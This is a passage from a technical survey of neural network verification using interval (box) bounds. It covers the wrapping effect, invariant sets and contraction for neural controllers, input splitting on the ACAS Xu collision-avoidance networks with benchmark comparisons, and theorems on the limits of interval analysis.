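The tolerance ε limits the distance to the smallest box around the next states, but even that box can contain states the system never reaches. Suppose a robot at position (x, y) keeps its x and moves vertically by u = x − y, so its next position is (x, x). This controller is a TLL network with a single affine function. If the robot starts with x in [0, 2] and y in [1, 2], its possible next positions form the diagonal from (0, 0) to (2, 2).

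The smallest box around the diagonal is the whole square [0, 2] × [0, 2]. An obstacle at [2, 3] × [−1, 0] touches this square only at the corner (2, 0), while the diagonal stays at least about 1.41 away from the obstacle. A verifier that has only the box can't rule the corner out, so it returns "unknown" for a safe system. A smaller ε doesn't help because the box is already as tight as possible. The next step would also start from the whole square, so unreachable states can produce more unreachable states, which is called the wrapping effect.

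One remedy is to have the verifier track an extra coordinate, d = x − y. After the step, d is exactly 0, but it would be 2 at the corner (2, 0), so the verifier can discard that corner.

Gould, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2025), in *Automatic and Scalable Safety Verification using Interval Reachability with Subspace Sampling*, used such coordinates on a platoon of vehicles passing an obstacle. The vehicles had conventional controllers instead of neural ones, but the difficulty was the same. With six vehicles, the plain boxes around the last vehicle's position overlapped the obstacle. They added the sum of position and velocity, for each vehicle and direction, as an extra coordinate, and used the interval for a sum, when it was tight, to narrow the intervals for position and velocity. The refined boxes no longer overlapped the obstacle, which proved the platoon safe. Zonotopes computed with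 the toolbox CORA also proved it safe.

| Vehicles | State variables | Plain boxes (not proved) | Refined boxes (proved) | Zonotopes (proved) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 0.013 s | 0.029 s | 3.1 s |
| 6 | 24 | 0.015 s | 2.0 s | 5.6 s |
| 9 | 36 | 0.025 s | 10.3 s | 10.6 s |
| 12 | 48 | 0.029 s | 35.0 s | 12.9 s |

The refined boxes lost their speed advantage as the platoon grew, because every extra coordinate adds more relations to check.

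### Polytopes that the state never leaves

A step-by-step calculation covers only a limited time. A forward-invariant set gives a guarantee for all future time, because a state that starts inside it never leaves. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026) train neural controllers together with such sets for continuous-time systems in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*.

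For a box, the condition is that each coordinate must not be increasing on the face where it is largest or decreasing on the face where it is smallest. Interval bounds on the rates of change can prove this with one evaluation per face, or 2n evaluations for a box with n coordinates.

Many mechanical systems have no invariant box around their resting point, whatever the controller does. If x₁ is a position and x₂ a velocity, the state leaves the box [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] from the corner (1, 1), where the position is already 1 and the velocity is positive. The controller sets only the acceleration, so it can't prevent this.

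Harapanahalli and Coogan lift the system to three dimensions by adding the coordinate y = x₁ + x₂, also limited to [−1, 1]. In the original plane this cuts off the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and leaves a hexagon. With the controller u = −2x₁ − 3x₂, the checks on the three upper faces are:

| Face | What the extra coordinate implies | Rate of change of the coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | x₂ = y − 1 lies in [−1, 0] | x₂, at most 0 |
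| x₂ = 1 | x₁ = y − 1 lies in [−1, 0] | −2x₁ − 3, at most −1 |
| y = 1 | x₁ + x₂ = 1 | −2(x₁ + x₂) = −2 |

The check also holds on the lower faces by symmetry, so the hexagon is invariant. Without the extra coordinate, x₂ could be anywhere in [−1, 1] on the first face, and the check would fail.

Rotating and stretching the coordinates can also work. With the same controller, the coordinates 2x₁ + x₂ and −x₁ − x₂ each shrink towards zero independently, so any box around the origin in these coordinates is invariant. Such a box is a slanted parallelogram in the original plane. Both changes of coordinates reduce looseness by aligning the box's faces with the system's motion.

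Training can tighten the bounds further. The loss function adds up how far each face is from passing its check, and gradient descent adjusts the controller until the interval bounds prove invariance. Gradient descent also adjusts how the lifted system behaves away from the states that correspond to real ones, which doesn't affect the real system but can make the bounds much tighter.

For a Segway, a self-balancing vehicle with three state variables, Harapanahalli and Coogan used slanted coordinates and allowed each of 11 physical parameters to be off by 2%. Compiling the program took 139 seconds and training took 11.4 seconds. FI-ODE, an earlier method that samples the boundary of the set, took 2,758 seconds, but its invariant set had a volume of 0.158, about 100 times that of Harapanahalli and Coogan's polytope (0.00152). They suspect FI-ODE's set is larger because the method can shape it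 during training, while their polytope is fixed in advance.

They also trained one controller network, shared by all the vehicles, for platoons of different lengths. The commands could have up to 10% more or less effect than intended. Each vehicle got one extra coordinate, the sum of its position and velocity.

| Vehicles | State variables | After lifting | Setup | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
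| 4 | 8 | 12 | 36 s | 7 s |
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 64 s | 58 s |
| 16 | 32 | 48 | 128 s | 170 s |
| 28 | 56 | 84 | 478 s | 1,040 s |

Even the longest platoon took only about 25 minutes in total, including the proof.

### Controllers that pull trajectories together

A drone has to follow a changing path, so staying inside a fixed set is not enough. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) train a controller so that any two nearby trajectories approach each other at an exponential rate c. A second network learns how to measure the distance between them. It outputs a matrix Θ(x), which defines the squared length of a small displacement v as vᵀMv, where M = ΘᵀΘ + aI and a is a positive constant.

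The condition involves the matrix

G = a(J + cI) + Θᵀ(Θ̇ + Θ(J + cI)),

where J contains the derivatives of the controlled system's motion with respect to the state, and Θ̇ is the rate at which Θ changes along a trajectory. Distances shrink at rate c if (G + Gᵀ)/2 has no positive eigenvalue anywhere in the region. Linear bound propagation gives an interval for each entry of G over the whole region, and the verifier then has to find the largest eigenvalue that any matrix within these intervals could have.

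For a system with 10 state variables, G has 100 entries, so trying every combination of interval endpoints would take 2¹⁰⁰ checks. But the worst choice of entries depends only on the signs of the eigenvector's 10 components. This leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 matrices to check, though that number doubles with each added state variable. A graphics card can check them in parallel, and the result is exact for the given intervals.

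The form of the expression also affects how loose the bounds are. The usual contraction condition uses the symmetric matrix S = G + Gᵀ. With one state variable and a = 0, S is simply 2G, but its usual formula multiplies out the brackets:

S = Θ²J + JΘ² + ΘΘ̇ + Θ̇Θ + 2cΘ².

For Θ in [0.5, 1], Θ̇ in [−2, −1.5], J in [−1, 1] and c = 0.5, interval arithmetic gives [−5.75, 1.5] for S and [−5, 0] for 2G. Only the second range proves contraction. Multiplying out repeats Θ and J, which makes the dependency problem worse.

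Harapanahalli and colleagues tested the method on a four-rotor drone modelled with 10 state variables. The region allowed positions within 10 units of the origin in each direction and roll and pitch angles of up to 22.5 degrees. They first trained on a region 1% as wide and enlarged it in stages, so that the bounds were never too loose to be useful. They also split the region into 100 pieces by roll and pitch. Training took 10,479 steps and 644 seconds on a desktop graphics card, and ended with a proof of contraction at rate 0.1 over the whole region. At that rate, the learned distance between two trajectories halves about every seven seconds.

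This proof does not guarantee that the drone stays in the region, and some simulated trajectories left it before returning. Tracking is guaranteed only if the drone starts close enough to the planned path. Under the paper's simplest rule, with the constants used for the quadrotor, the initial error can be at most about a seventh of the path's distance from the edge of the region. The roll limit is 0.39 radians from the centre, so this rule allows a combined initial error over all 10 variables, each in its own units, of at most about 0.055.

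Training can also aim for smaller reachable sets. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) penalize the widths of the sets that a controller produces over several steps. In tests on a quadrotor and a block-pushing robot, this made the sets much tighter and tracking only slightly worse. Their sets keep linear relations between variables. An interval tool was slightly faster on the quadrotor's equations of motion alone, but up to 95% of its reachable sets were infinitely large. In long runs with a neural controller, 42% of Shen and Chou's sets also became infinite, despite keeping linear relations. Splitting the starting set into eight pieces reduced this to 24%.

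## Splitting the input into smaller boxes: aircraft collision avoidance networks

When box bounds are too loose to prove a requirement, a verifier can split the input set into smaller boxes and check each one. If the requirement holds on every box, it holds on the whole set. This method suits networks with few inputs. Its standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each ACAS Xu network has only five inputs.

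### How cutting tightens the bounds

In the earlier example, y = ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 1) with x in [−1, 1], the output is always 1 but the box bounds are [−1, 3]. On a piece of the input interval with width w, the intervals of both hidden neurons also have width w, and the subtraction adds the two widths. The output bounds are therefore [1 − w, 1 + w], which proves y > 0 once w is below 1. Cutting [−1, 1] in half gives w = 1 and a lower bound of 0, which is not enough to prove y > 0. A program that only halves intervals therefore needs four pieces, though three equal ones are enough.

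Stricter requirements take more pieces. Proving y > 0.9 takes at least 21 equal pieces, because w must be below 0.1. No number of pieces is enough to prove y ≥ 1, although it is true, because the lower bound 1 − w is always below 1. With plain boxes, splitting is sure to prove a true requirement only if the requirement holds with some margin.

Cutting also helps to find counterexamples if the verifier runs the network at the midpoint of each piece. The network ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(1 − x), which has the same box bounds, outputs 2x + 1 on [−1, 1] and violates y > 0 for some inputs. At the midpoint of [−1, 1] the output is 1, which satisfies the property. After one cut, the midpoint of the left half is −0.5, where the output is 0, so the verifier reports "violated".

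The error shrinks in proportion to the width of the input box because an affine layer with weights W turns a radius r into |W|r, and a ReLU never widens an interval. The output interval is therefore at most L times as wide as the input box, for some constant L that depends on the weights. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) use this bound in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* to prove that cutting every input into N equal parts leaves an error of at most 2Lw/N, where w is the width of the original box.

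They expect splitting to work faster on networks whose output changes slowly with the input. However, L measures how much the box calculation widens intervals, and the calculation can widen them far more than the network does. In the example, L is 2 even though the output is constant. L can be very large in a deep network, and the number of pieces grows with it.

### Five inputs and 3,072 inputs

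Cutting each of n inputs into k parts makes kⁿ boxes, because every part of one input combines with every part of the others. (The printed formula in Wang and colleagues' theorem includes only the k boxes along the diagonal, but covering the input set takes all kⁿ.) With five inputs, halving each one makes 32 boxes and cutting each into ten parts makes 100,000, which is still manageable. With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, halving each one makes 2³⁰⁷² boxes, a number with 925 digits.

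Splitting the ranges of only a few pixels barely narrows the output bounds. If all 3,072 pixels contribute equally to the width of the bounds, halving the ranges of ten makes 1,024 boxes, each with bounds only about 0.16% narrower. A verifier can save work by splitting only the boxes it has not yet decided, but this saves little if nearly all of them remain undecided.

### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu advises an aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. It uses 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers of 50. The inputs are the distance between the aircraft, two angles that describe their relative directions, and their two speeds. The outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong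 right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

The standard benchmark has ten requirements, called properties. Property 1 says that if the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500. Property 3 says that if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. Property 1 limits a single output, while property 3 compares outputs. Their input boxes also differ greatly in size:

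| Input | Full range | Property 1 | Property 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, in feet | 0 to 60,760 | 55,948 to 60,760 | 1,500 to 1,800 |
| Angle θ, in radians | −3.14 to 3.14 | full range | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| Angle ψ, in radians | −3.14 to 3.14 | full range | 3.10 to 3.14 |
| Own speed | 100 to 1,200 | 1,145 to 1,200 | 980 to 1,200 |
| Intruder's speed | 0 to 1,200 | 0 to 60 | 960 to 1,200 |

Cutting the box for property 1 until its distance and angle ranges are as narrow as those of property 3 would produce more than 100,000 pieces.

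### ReluVal

Before 2018, verifiers that could settle such requirements, including Reluplex, relied on constraint solvers. Wang and colleagues replaced the solver with interval arithmetic in a program called ReluVal. It bounds the output with symbolic intervals, which carry formulas in terms of the inputs through the layers. If the bounds don't prove the requirement, ReluVal runs the network at a sample point, by default the midpoint of the box. If that point isn't a counterexample, ReluVal splits the box in half along one input and repeats these steps on each half.

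How much a split tightens the bounds depends on which input is split. Wang and colleagues use the network ReLU(2x + 3y) − ReLU(x + y), with x in [4, 6], y in [1, 5] and the requirement that the output is at most 20. Plain interval arithmetic gives an output range of [0, 22]. Halving the range of x lowers the upper bound only to 21, but halving the range of y lowers it to 20, which proves the requirement. ReluVal multiplies the width of each input's range by a bound on how fast the output changes with that input, and splits the input with the largest product. Here the output equals x + 2y, so the products are 2 for x and 8 for y, and ReluVal splits y.

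Symbolic intervals give the exact range, [6, 16], without splitting the input. When a ReLU's input could be either positive or negative, ReluVal may have to replace its formula with numeric bounds. Smaller boxes leave fewer such ReLUs. Once a box has none, its symbolic bounds are exact, while the error of plain interval bounds only keeps halving as the splitting continues.

Symbolic intervals reduced the average number of successive cuts by 49% compared with splitting plain intervals, and reduced the running time by up to 99.99%, a factor of 10,000. The time saving is much larger because each level of cuts doubles the number of pieces. For example, going from 26 levels to 13 reduces the number of pieces from 67 million to 8,192. Choosing which input to cut, instead of going through the inputs in a fixed order, reduced the running time by up to 96%.

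Wang and colleagues report that ReluVal was 200 times faster than Reluplex on average, over the ten standard properties and five new ones. The ratios vary widely, as these six properties show:

| Property | Networks | Reluplex | ReluVal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | over 443,560 s | 14,603 s | over 30 |
| 2 | 34 | 123,420 s | 117,243 s | 1.1 |
| 3 | 42 | 35,040 s | 19,019 s | 1.8 |
| 4 | 42 | 13,920 s | 442 s | 32 |
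| 6 | 1 | 220,331 s | 47 s | 4,729 |
| 9 | 1 | 116,442 s | 15,640 s | 7 |

The median ratio over all 15 properties is 107. The total running times differ by a factor of only about 8.5, because property 2 took two thirds of ReluVal's time. The true factor is higher, since Reluplex ran out of time on several properties. Some of ReluVal's advantage probably came from using many processor cores. It can do this easily because the pieces of the input are independent, whereas a solver is hard to parallelize.

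ReluVal also found a counterexample for each of 40 violated requirements, while a strong gradient-based attack with 50 random starting points found one for 24.

A user can also keep cutting after the first counterexample to find where a requirement fails. In one test, a network had to advise "strong right" at every distance from 400 to 10,000 feet, with the other four inputs fixed. ReluVal cut this range into about 262,000 pieces, proved the requirement up to about 6,402 feet, and found counterexamples beyond that. Cutting all five inputs as finely would make about 10²⁷ boxes.

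On a digit classifier with 784 inputs, ReluVal proved 956 of 1,000 images robust when each pixel could change by up to one grey level, and 721 when it could change by up to two. The ReluVal paper's overall figure for this network, 39.4% of 5,000 images, seems to count the same 1,000 images at five radii, where the radius is the largest change allowed per pixel. That would leave about 290 proofs for radii of three, four and five combined. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) reports that ReluVal always timed out at radii of five or more. It presents a successor, Neurify, which keeps linear bounds for ReLUs that could be either active or inactive, and which was on average 20 times faster than ReluVal on ACAS Xu.

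### Agate and SuperSimple in 2026

Agate, an unfinished verifier that David Shriver entered in VNN-COMP 2026, shows how well input splitting works with plain boxes. It combines IBP and input splitting with a simple attack, and usually runs both on a graphics card. It came 13th and last, with a score of zero, partly because a late bug made its counterexamples invalid. The organizers counted 955 incorrect results or missing counterexamples. The number of requirements it proved is a better measure of the method than its score.

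SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool by Konstantin Kaulen, takes the opposite approach. After an attack, it computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds on the whole input set and returns "unknown" if these aren't tight enough. It never splits. The results that Ladner and colleagues published include these numbers of proved requirements:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Best tools | Agate | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
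| ACAS Xu | 5 | 139 | 85 | 54 |
| TLL Verify Bench (lattice networks) | 2 | 20 | 6 | not listed |
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 30 | 418 | 162 | 161 |
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing controller) | 4 | 59 | 0 | 14 |
| CORA (image classifiers) | 784 or 3,072 | 25 | 0 | 21 |
| MalBeWare (malware classifiers) | about 4,000 | 121 | 0 | 120 |

On ACAS Xu, both verifiers proved a much larger share of the requirements when the input boxes were small. Agate proved 82 of the 84 true requirements under properties 3 and 4, which have small boxes, but only 3 of the 45 under property 1. SuperSimple proved 54 of the 84 and none of the 45. On the small boxes, splitting therefore more than made up for Agate's looser bounds.

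The best tools proved property 1 on all 45 networks. PyRAT, which uses zonotopes and can also split inputs, took 1.1 to 2.8 seconds per network. Agate proved three networks, taking 38 to 97 seconds each, with a time limit of 116 seconds. Tighter bounds can greatly reduce the number of splits needed, as they did for ReluVal.

Having few inputs doesn't always make splitting effective. The LinearizeNN networks have only four inputs, but each combines an image generator with a controller and has about 200,000 parameters. The requirement compares the controller's output with a linear function of the same inputs, so proving it depends on cancellation between the two, which box bounds don't capture. Agate proved none of the 59 true requirements, while several other tools each proved all of them. Box bounds are also loose on the lattice networks, which have only two inputs.

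On the image and malware classifiers, SuperSimple came close to the best tools without splitting, while Agate proved nothing, perhaps partly because it was unfinished. Some of the networks in the CORA benchmark were trained with IBP, which should make plain box bounds more useful.

### Splitting on ReLUs instead

Verifiers for networks with many inputs usually split on unsettled ReLUs, with one case where the neuron is active and one where it outputs 0. *Learning to Split* (2025) points out that N ReLUs can produce up to 2ᴺ combinations of cases. But the verifier recomputes its bounds after each split, which often settles other neurons.

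A toy network from Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, shows the difference. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each range over [−2, 2], its output is

y = −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂),

and the requirement is y > −5. The output equals −|x₁ + x₂|, which is never below −4. Plain boxes give each hidden neuron the range [0, 4], so the lower bound on y is −8. Halving both inputs makes four boxes and raises the bound to −4 on each.

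Splitting on the first ReLU takes only two cases. If x₁ + x₂ is at least zero, the second neuron outputs 0 and y is −(x₁ + x₂), which is at least −4. The other case is symmetric. If the network instead adds up n inputs and the requirement is y > −(2n + 1), repeatedly halving inputs takes 2ⁿ boxes with plain interval bounds, but splitting on the ReLU still takes two cases. (A linear relaxation proves this requirement without any split.) *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) explains that a neuron usually depends on many inputs, so one ReLU split restricts them all at once.

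Plain boxes cannot use this restriction. After the split, they still give the second neuron the range [0, 4] because they don't record that its input is the negative of the first neuron's. In the earlier example, ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 1), the box bounds are too loose even though both ReLUs are already settled and there is nothing to split. ReLU splitting therefore works best with methods that keep linear relations between neurons. Input splitting works with any method that accepts a box, since each piece is also a box, as *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) notes.

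Input splitting also works with any of the usual activation functions. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) explains that splitting on tanh or sigmoid neurons can tighten the bounds but cannot make a verifier complete, because these functions stay curved however often the verifier splits a neuron's range.

The choice between splitting inputs and splitting ReLUs depends largely on whether the problem has fewer inputs or fewer unsettled ReLUs. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and up to 300 unsettled ReLUs, which favours splitting inputs. Splitting ReLUs suits the convolutional digit classifier of Yang and colleagues better, because its images have 784 pixels and box bounds left only 186 ReLUs unsettled for one of them. Bunel and colleagues likewise found that splitting inputs worked well on small problems, but was too slow with many inputs or ineffective on convolutional networks.

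Several current verifiers can split both inputs and ReLUs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks, while CORA splits both at once. With either kind of split, α,β-CROWN can also discard the part of a piece that it has already proved safe. On a set of controller stability problems, this cut the total running time by more than half.

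## Classification tasks that no network can be proved to solve with boxes

Box bounds depend on how a network computes its function, so a designer could try to avoid splitting by finding another network that performs the same task and has tight bounds. Earlier theorems had shown that, for any chosen error, some network succeeds to within that error. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman and colleagues prove that no network fully succeeds, even on a task with three points on a line.

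### Three intervals with the same bounds

The example of Mirman and colleagues is a network with one input x, which computes

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x),

g₁ = ReLU(2 − h₁ − h₂), g₂ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 2),

f = g₁ − ReLU(1 − g₂).

Since h₁ + h₂ = |x|, the output is 1 at x = 0, falls to 0 at ±1 and to −1 at ±2, and returns to 0 at ±3. It is never negative on [−1, 1] and never positive on [−3, −1] or [1, 3]. Interval analysis can't prove any of this:

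| | x in [−3, −1] | x in [−1, 1] | x in [1, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0 | [0, 1] | [1, 3] |
| h₂ | [1, 3] | [0, 1] | 0 |
| g₁ | [0, 1] | [0, 2] | [0, 1] |
| g₂ | [0, 1] | 0 | [0, 1] |
| Box bounds on f | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| True range of f | [−1, 0] | [0, 1] | [−1, 0] |

On the middle interval, the output could be −1 only if h₁ = h₂ = 1, which would require x to be both 1 and −1. On the outer intervals, the output could be 1 only if g₁ = g₂ = 1, which would require |x| to be both 1 and 3.

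On an interval of radius a around −2, 0 or 2, the output has the right sign for every a below 1, but the box bounds prove this only for a below 0.5.

### Complete provability

The general theorem concerns the points −2, 0 and 2 with labels −1, 1 and −1. A network classifies a point correctly if its output has the same sign as the label. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so intervals of radius less than 1 around them do not overlap. Mirman and colleagues call a network completely provable if, for every point and every radius below 1, interval analysis proves that the output has the correct sign on the whole interval.

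They prove that no ReLU network is completely provable for these three points, whatever its depth or width, and whether it is fully connected, convolutional or residual. Three is the smallest number of points for which this happens. For −2 and 0 alone, the network x + 1 has exact box bounds and the right sign at every radius below 1.

The proof starts from the fact that a completely provable network would have to be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside. By continuity, its output would be 0 at both −1 and 1, so two different inputs would have the same output. Mirman and colleagues show that this always costs precision somewhere. If a ReLU network sends several inputs to the same value, some box strictly inside the smallest box around those inputs has computed bounds that include that value. ("Strictly inside" applies only to coordinates in which the outer box has any width.)

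For the three points, this gives an interval [a, b] strictly inside [−1, 1] whose computed output includes 0. The interval around 0 with radius max(|a|, |b|) contains [a, b], and enlarging an input box never tightens the output bounds. Interval analysis therefore fails at that radius, which is below 1.

A smaller network for the same task, 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = 1 − |x|, shows where the inner box comes from. The inputs −1 and 1 give the hidden pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0), which both sum to 1. The smallest box around these pairs is the unit square, whose centre (½, ½) also sums to 1. The input interval [−½, ½] already produces a hidden box, [0, ½] × [0, ½], that contains this centre. On that interval, the box method computes the output range [0, 1], although the true output never falls below ½.

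The full proof breaks the network into elementary operations. Two different inputs can have the same output only if some operation merges them, typically an addition or a ReLU. When an addition merges two pairs, the centre of the box around them has the same sum. When a ReLU merges two different numbers, neither is positive, so their midpoint also becomes 0. In both cases, a point strictly inside the box also produces the merged value. Mirman and colleagues then work backwards through the earlier operations and show that an input box strictly inside the original one produces bounds that include this point.

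The theorem applies only to a single pass over the whole box. Splitting [−a, a] at zero makes the bounds for 1 − |x| exact on both halves. The theorem also doesn't cover activation functions that both rise and fall. If a network could use the absolute value as a basic operation, interval analysis would map [−a, a] exactly to [0, a]. But in preliminary experiments, Mirman and colleagues found that such activations made networks no easier to train or verify.

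### The limit for one hidden layer

For networks with one hidden layer, interval analysis can fail even at a fixed radius well below 1. Mirman and colleagues consider k points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with labels alternating between −1 and 1, and require the network's output to equal the label exactly at each point. They prove that if k is at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5, interval analysis can't prove any one-hidden-layer ReLU network robust at radius α on all the points. This threshold is 9 points for α = 0.5 and 25 for α = 0.1.

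This follows from how much the output's slope must change. The output must change by 2 across each gap of length 2, so somewhere in each gap its slope is at least 1 in size. The sign of that slope alternates from gap to gap, so the slope must change by at least 2 from one gap to the next. It changes only where a hidden neuron switches on or off, and each neuron that switches stays on all the way out to one side, so it is active at one of the two end points. Even without the first and last gaps, these changes add up to at least 2(k − 4). At one of the end points, the active neurons therefore have slopes whose sizes add up to at least k − 4.

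These slopes largely cancel in the true output, but interval analysis adds their sizes. Its bounds at that end point therefore extend at least α(k − 4) to either side of the true value, which is −1 or 1, and include 0 once k reaches 4 + 1/α. Interval analysis thus already fails to prove any network correct on 6 points for α = 0.5 and on 14 points for α = 0.1, so the numbers in the theorem are not the smallest possible.

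The condition that outputs equal −1 or 1 at the points is essential. Without it, a network's outputs can grow fast enough to stay larger in magnitude than the accumulated looseness of the bounds. For α = 0.5, one such network starts with the line 1 − x, and half a unit after each point its slope reverses and becomes ten times steeper. The outputs at the first four points are −1, 13.5, −131.5 and 1,318.5, and the box bounds extend 0.5, 6, 61 and 611 to either side. The outputs grow exponentially, but their signs are provable at every point, however many there are.

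Robustness itself is easy to achieve on such data. For any finite set of labelled points on a line, Mirman and colleagues build a one-hidden-layer network that is robust at every radius below half the smallest distance between points, by adding one triangular bump per point. In the journal version, *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2022) call it a paradox that a robust classifier exists for every dataset, yet for some simple datasets interval analysis can't prove any classifier robust.

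### Networks with nearly exact box bounds

Let f be a continuous function on a closed, bounded set of inputs, and let δ be any positive error. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) had proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that there is a ReLU network whose box bounds on every input box in that set are within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on that box. The classical universal approximation theorem guarantees only that the network's output is close to f at each point, so its box bounds could still be useless.

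For example, the networks 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) both compute the function that equals 1 up to x = 0, falls linearly to 0 at x = 1 and then stays there. On [0, 2], the box bounds are [−1, 2] for the first network and exactly [0, 1] for the second. The second network's bounds are tighter because each of its ReLUs cuts off impossible values on one side.

Baader and colleagues' construction uses the same kind of clipping. It cuts the graph of f into horizontal slices of height at most δ/2, and a separate subnetwork approximates each slice. Clipping keeps each subnetwork's computed output within its slice, even if the bounds inside the subnetwork are loose. If f stays well above or well below a slice throughout an input box, the bounds for that slice are exact. Only slices near the true minimum or maximum of f on the box can add error. There are at most two of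 these at each end, so the error there is at most δ.

To build a slice, Baader and colleagues lay a grid over the input space and add up "bumps", functions that equal 1 on a rectangle of grid points and fall to 0 before the next grid points. Bumps on single grid cells could approximate f at each point but would give poor interval bounds. If an input box covers parts of two cells, neither cell's bump equals 1 on the whole box, so the computed lower bound can be 0 even if f is high throughout the box. The construction therefore includes larger bumps, so that any box on which f is high enough lies inside at least one of them.

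This makes the networks very large. Suppose f is defined for inputs between 0 and 1 and never changes by more than the largest change in any one input. For δ = 0.2, a grid spacing of 0.1 is enough. Each axis then has 11 grid values and 66 possible ranges between them, so a slice can have up to 66² = 4,356 bumps with two inputs and about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ with ten.

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to most common activation functions, including the sigmoid, tanh and ELU. Its proof works for any activation that a network can use to build an increasing function that levels off on both sides. With ReLU, for instance, ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from −1 to 0. Stretching such a function gives an approximate step, and subtracting one step from another gives a bump. For ReLU networks, this construction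 reduces the number of neurons by a linear factor, but the number is still exponential in the size of the input domain.

### A fixed error and a shrinking margin

In the positive theorem, the error δ is fixed before the network is chosen. For the function 1 − |x| with δ = 0.1, the true minimum on an interval of radius ε around 0 is 1 − ε, so the computed lower bound is at least 0.9 − ε. This proves the right sign for every radius below 0.9, and a network for δ = 0.01 does so for every radius below 0.99. Complete provability requires one network to work at every radius below 1, but the margin 1 − ε falls below any fixed error as the radius approaches 1.

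For the three points, two hidden neurons are enough to show this. For any s between 0 and 1, consider the network

s − ReLU(x − 1 + s) − ReLU(−x − 1 + s).

Its output is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside. Around −2 and 2 the box bounds are exact for every radius below 1. Around 0 they prove the right sign for every radius below 1 − s/2:

| s | Output at 0 | Radii proved around 0 |
|---|---|---|
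| 1 | 1 | below 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | below 0.9 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | below 0.99 |

Every radius below 1 is therefore provable for some network, but no single network makes them all provable. In this family, networks with a larger provable radius also have a smaller output at 0. Multiplying the network by 1/s restores that output to 1 but makes the slopes steeper.

Baader and colleagues write that for any trained network, there is another that is equally accurate and "as certifiable with interval analysis" as the first is with a complete verifier. This claim is stronger than their theorem and is true only up to the error δ. For example, a complete verifier can prove that 1 − |x| is positive at every radius below 1 around 0. By the later impossibility theorem, interval analysis cannot do the same for any network that also classifies the outer points correctly.

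### Why such networks are hard to construct

A better construction could need fewer neurons for some functions, but Wang and colleagues prove that no efficient method works in general. They consider networks whose inputs and output lie between 0 and 1, and ask how hard it is to estimate both ends of the output range to within δ. This is trivial when δ is at least ½, because ½ is then within δ of both ends. For any smaller δ, they show that the problem is strictly harder than NP-complete problems, under the standard assumption that coNP is not contained in NP.

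As with the lower check for lattice networks, the difficulty comes from Boolean satisfiability. A network can encode a formula so that the network's maximum output is close to 1 if the formula is satisfiable and close to 0 otherwise. An estimate of that maximum with an error well below ½ therefore shows whether the formula is satisfiable.

If a program could quickly convert any network into one with nearly exact box bounds, a single pass over the unit box would solve this estimation problem, so under the same assumption no such program exists. The conversion remains hard with any other abstraction whose bounds are quick to compute, even when the original network is already robust.

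### Floating-point networks

The theorems so far treat inputs, weights and outputs as real numbers. The limit disappears for networks that use the rounded arithmetic of computers. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any function on inputs between −1 and 1, continuous or not, there is a floating-point network whose interval bounds on every box exactly match the smallest and largest values of the rounded function on that box.

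This is possible because a computer can represent only finitely many numbers. If the three points are scaled down to −1, 0 and 1, the middle interval may have any radius below 0.5. In 32-bit arithmetic, the largest representable number below 0.5 is 0.5 − 2⁻²⁵. The output can jump from clearly positive at one of these two numbers to clearly negative at the other, so the margin never has to shrink to zero. The proof for real numbers fails here at its first step, which uses continuity to show that the output is 0 at the boundary.

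The theorem covers nearly all activation functions in practical use and even the identity, which leaves its input unchanged. A network that uses only the identity computes a single affine function in real arithmetic, but rounding lets it compute much more. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, adding 2⁵² to a number between 0 and 1 and then subtracting 2⁵² rounds that number to 0 or 1, so two affine layers can compute a step function.

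Hwang and colleagues conclude that for any robust floating-point classifier, interval analysis can prove the robustness of some network that makes the same predictions. Their intervals use the network's own rounding, so the result applies to the arithmetic that the computer performs, unlike a proof about real numbers. The result assumes a fixed order of addition, because a different order can change the rounding and therefore the function that the network computes.

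### Richer abstractions

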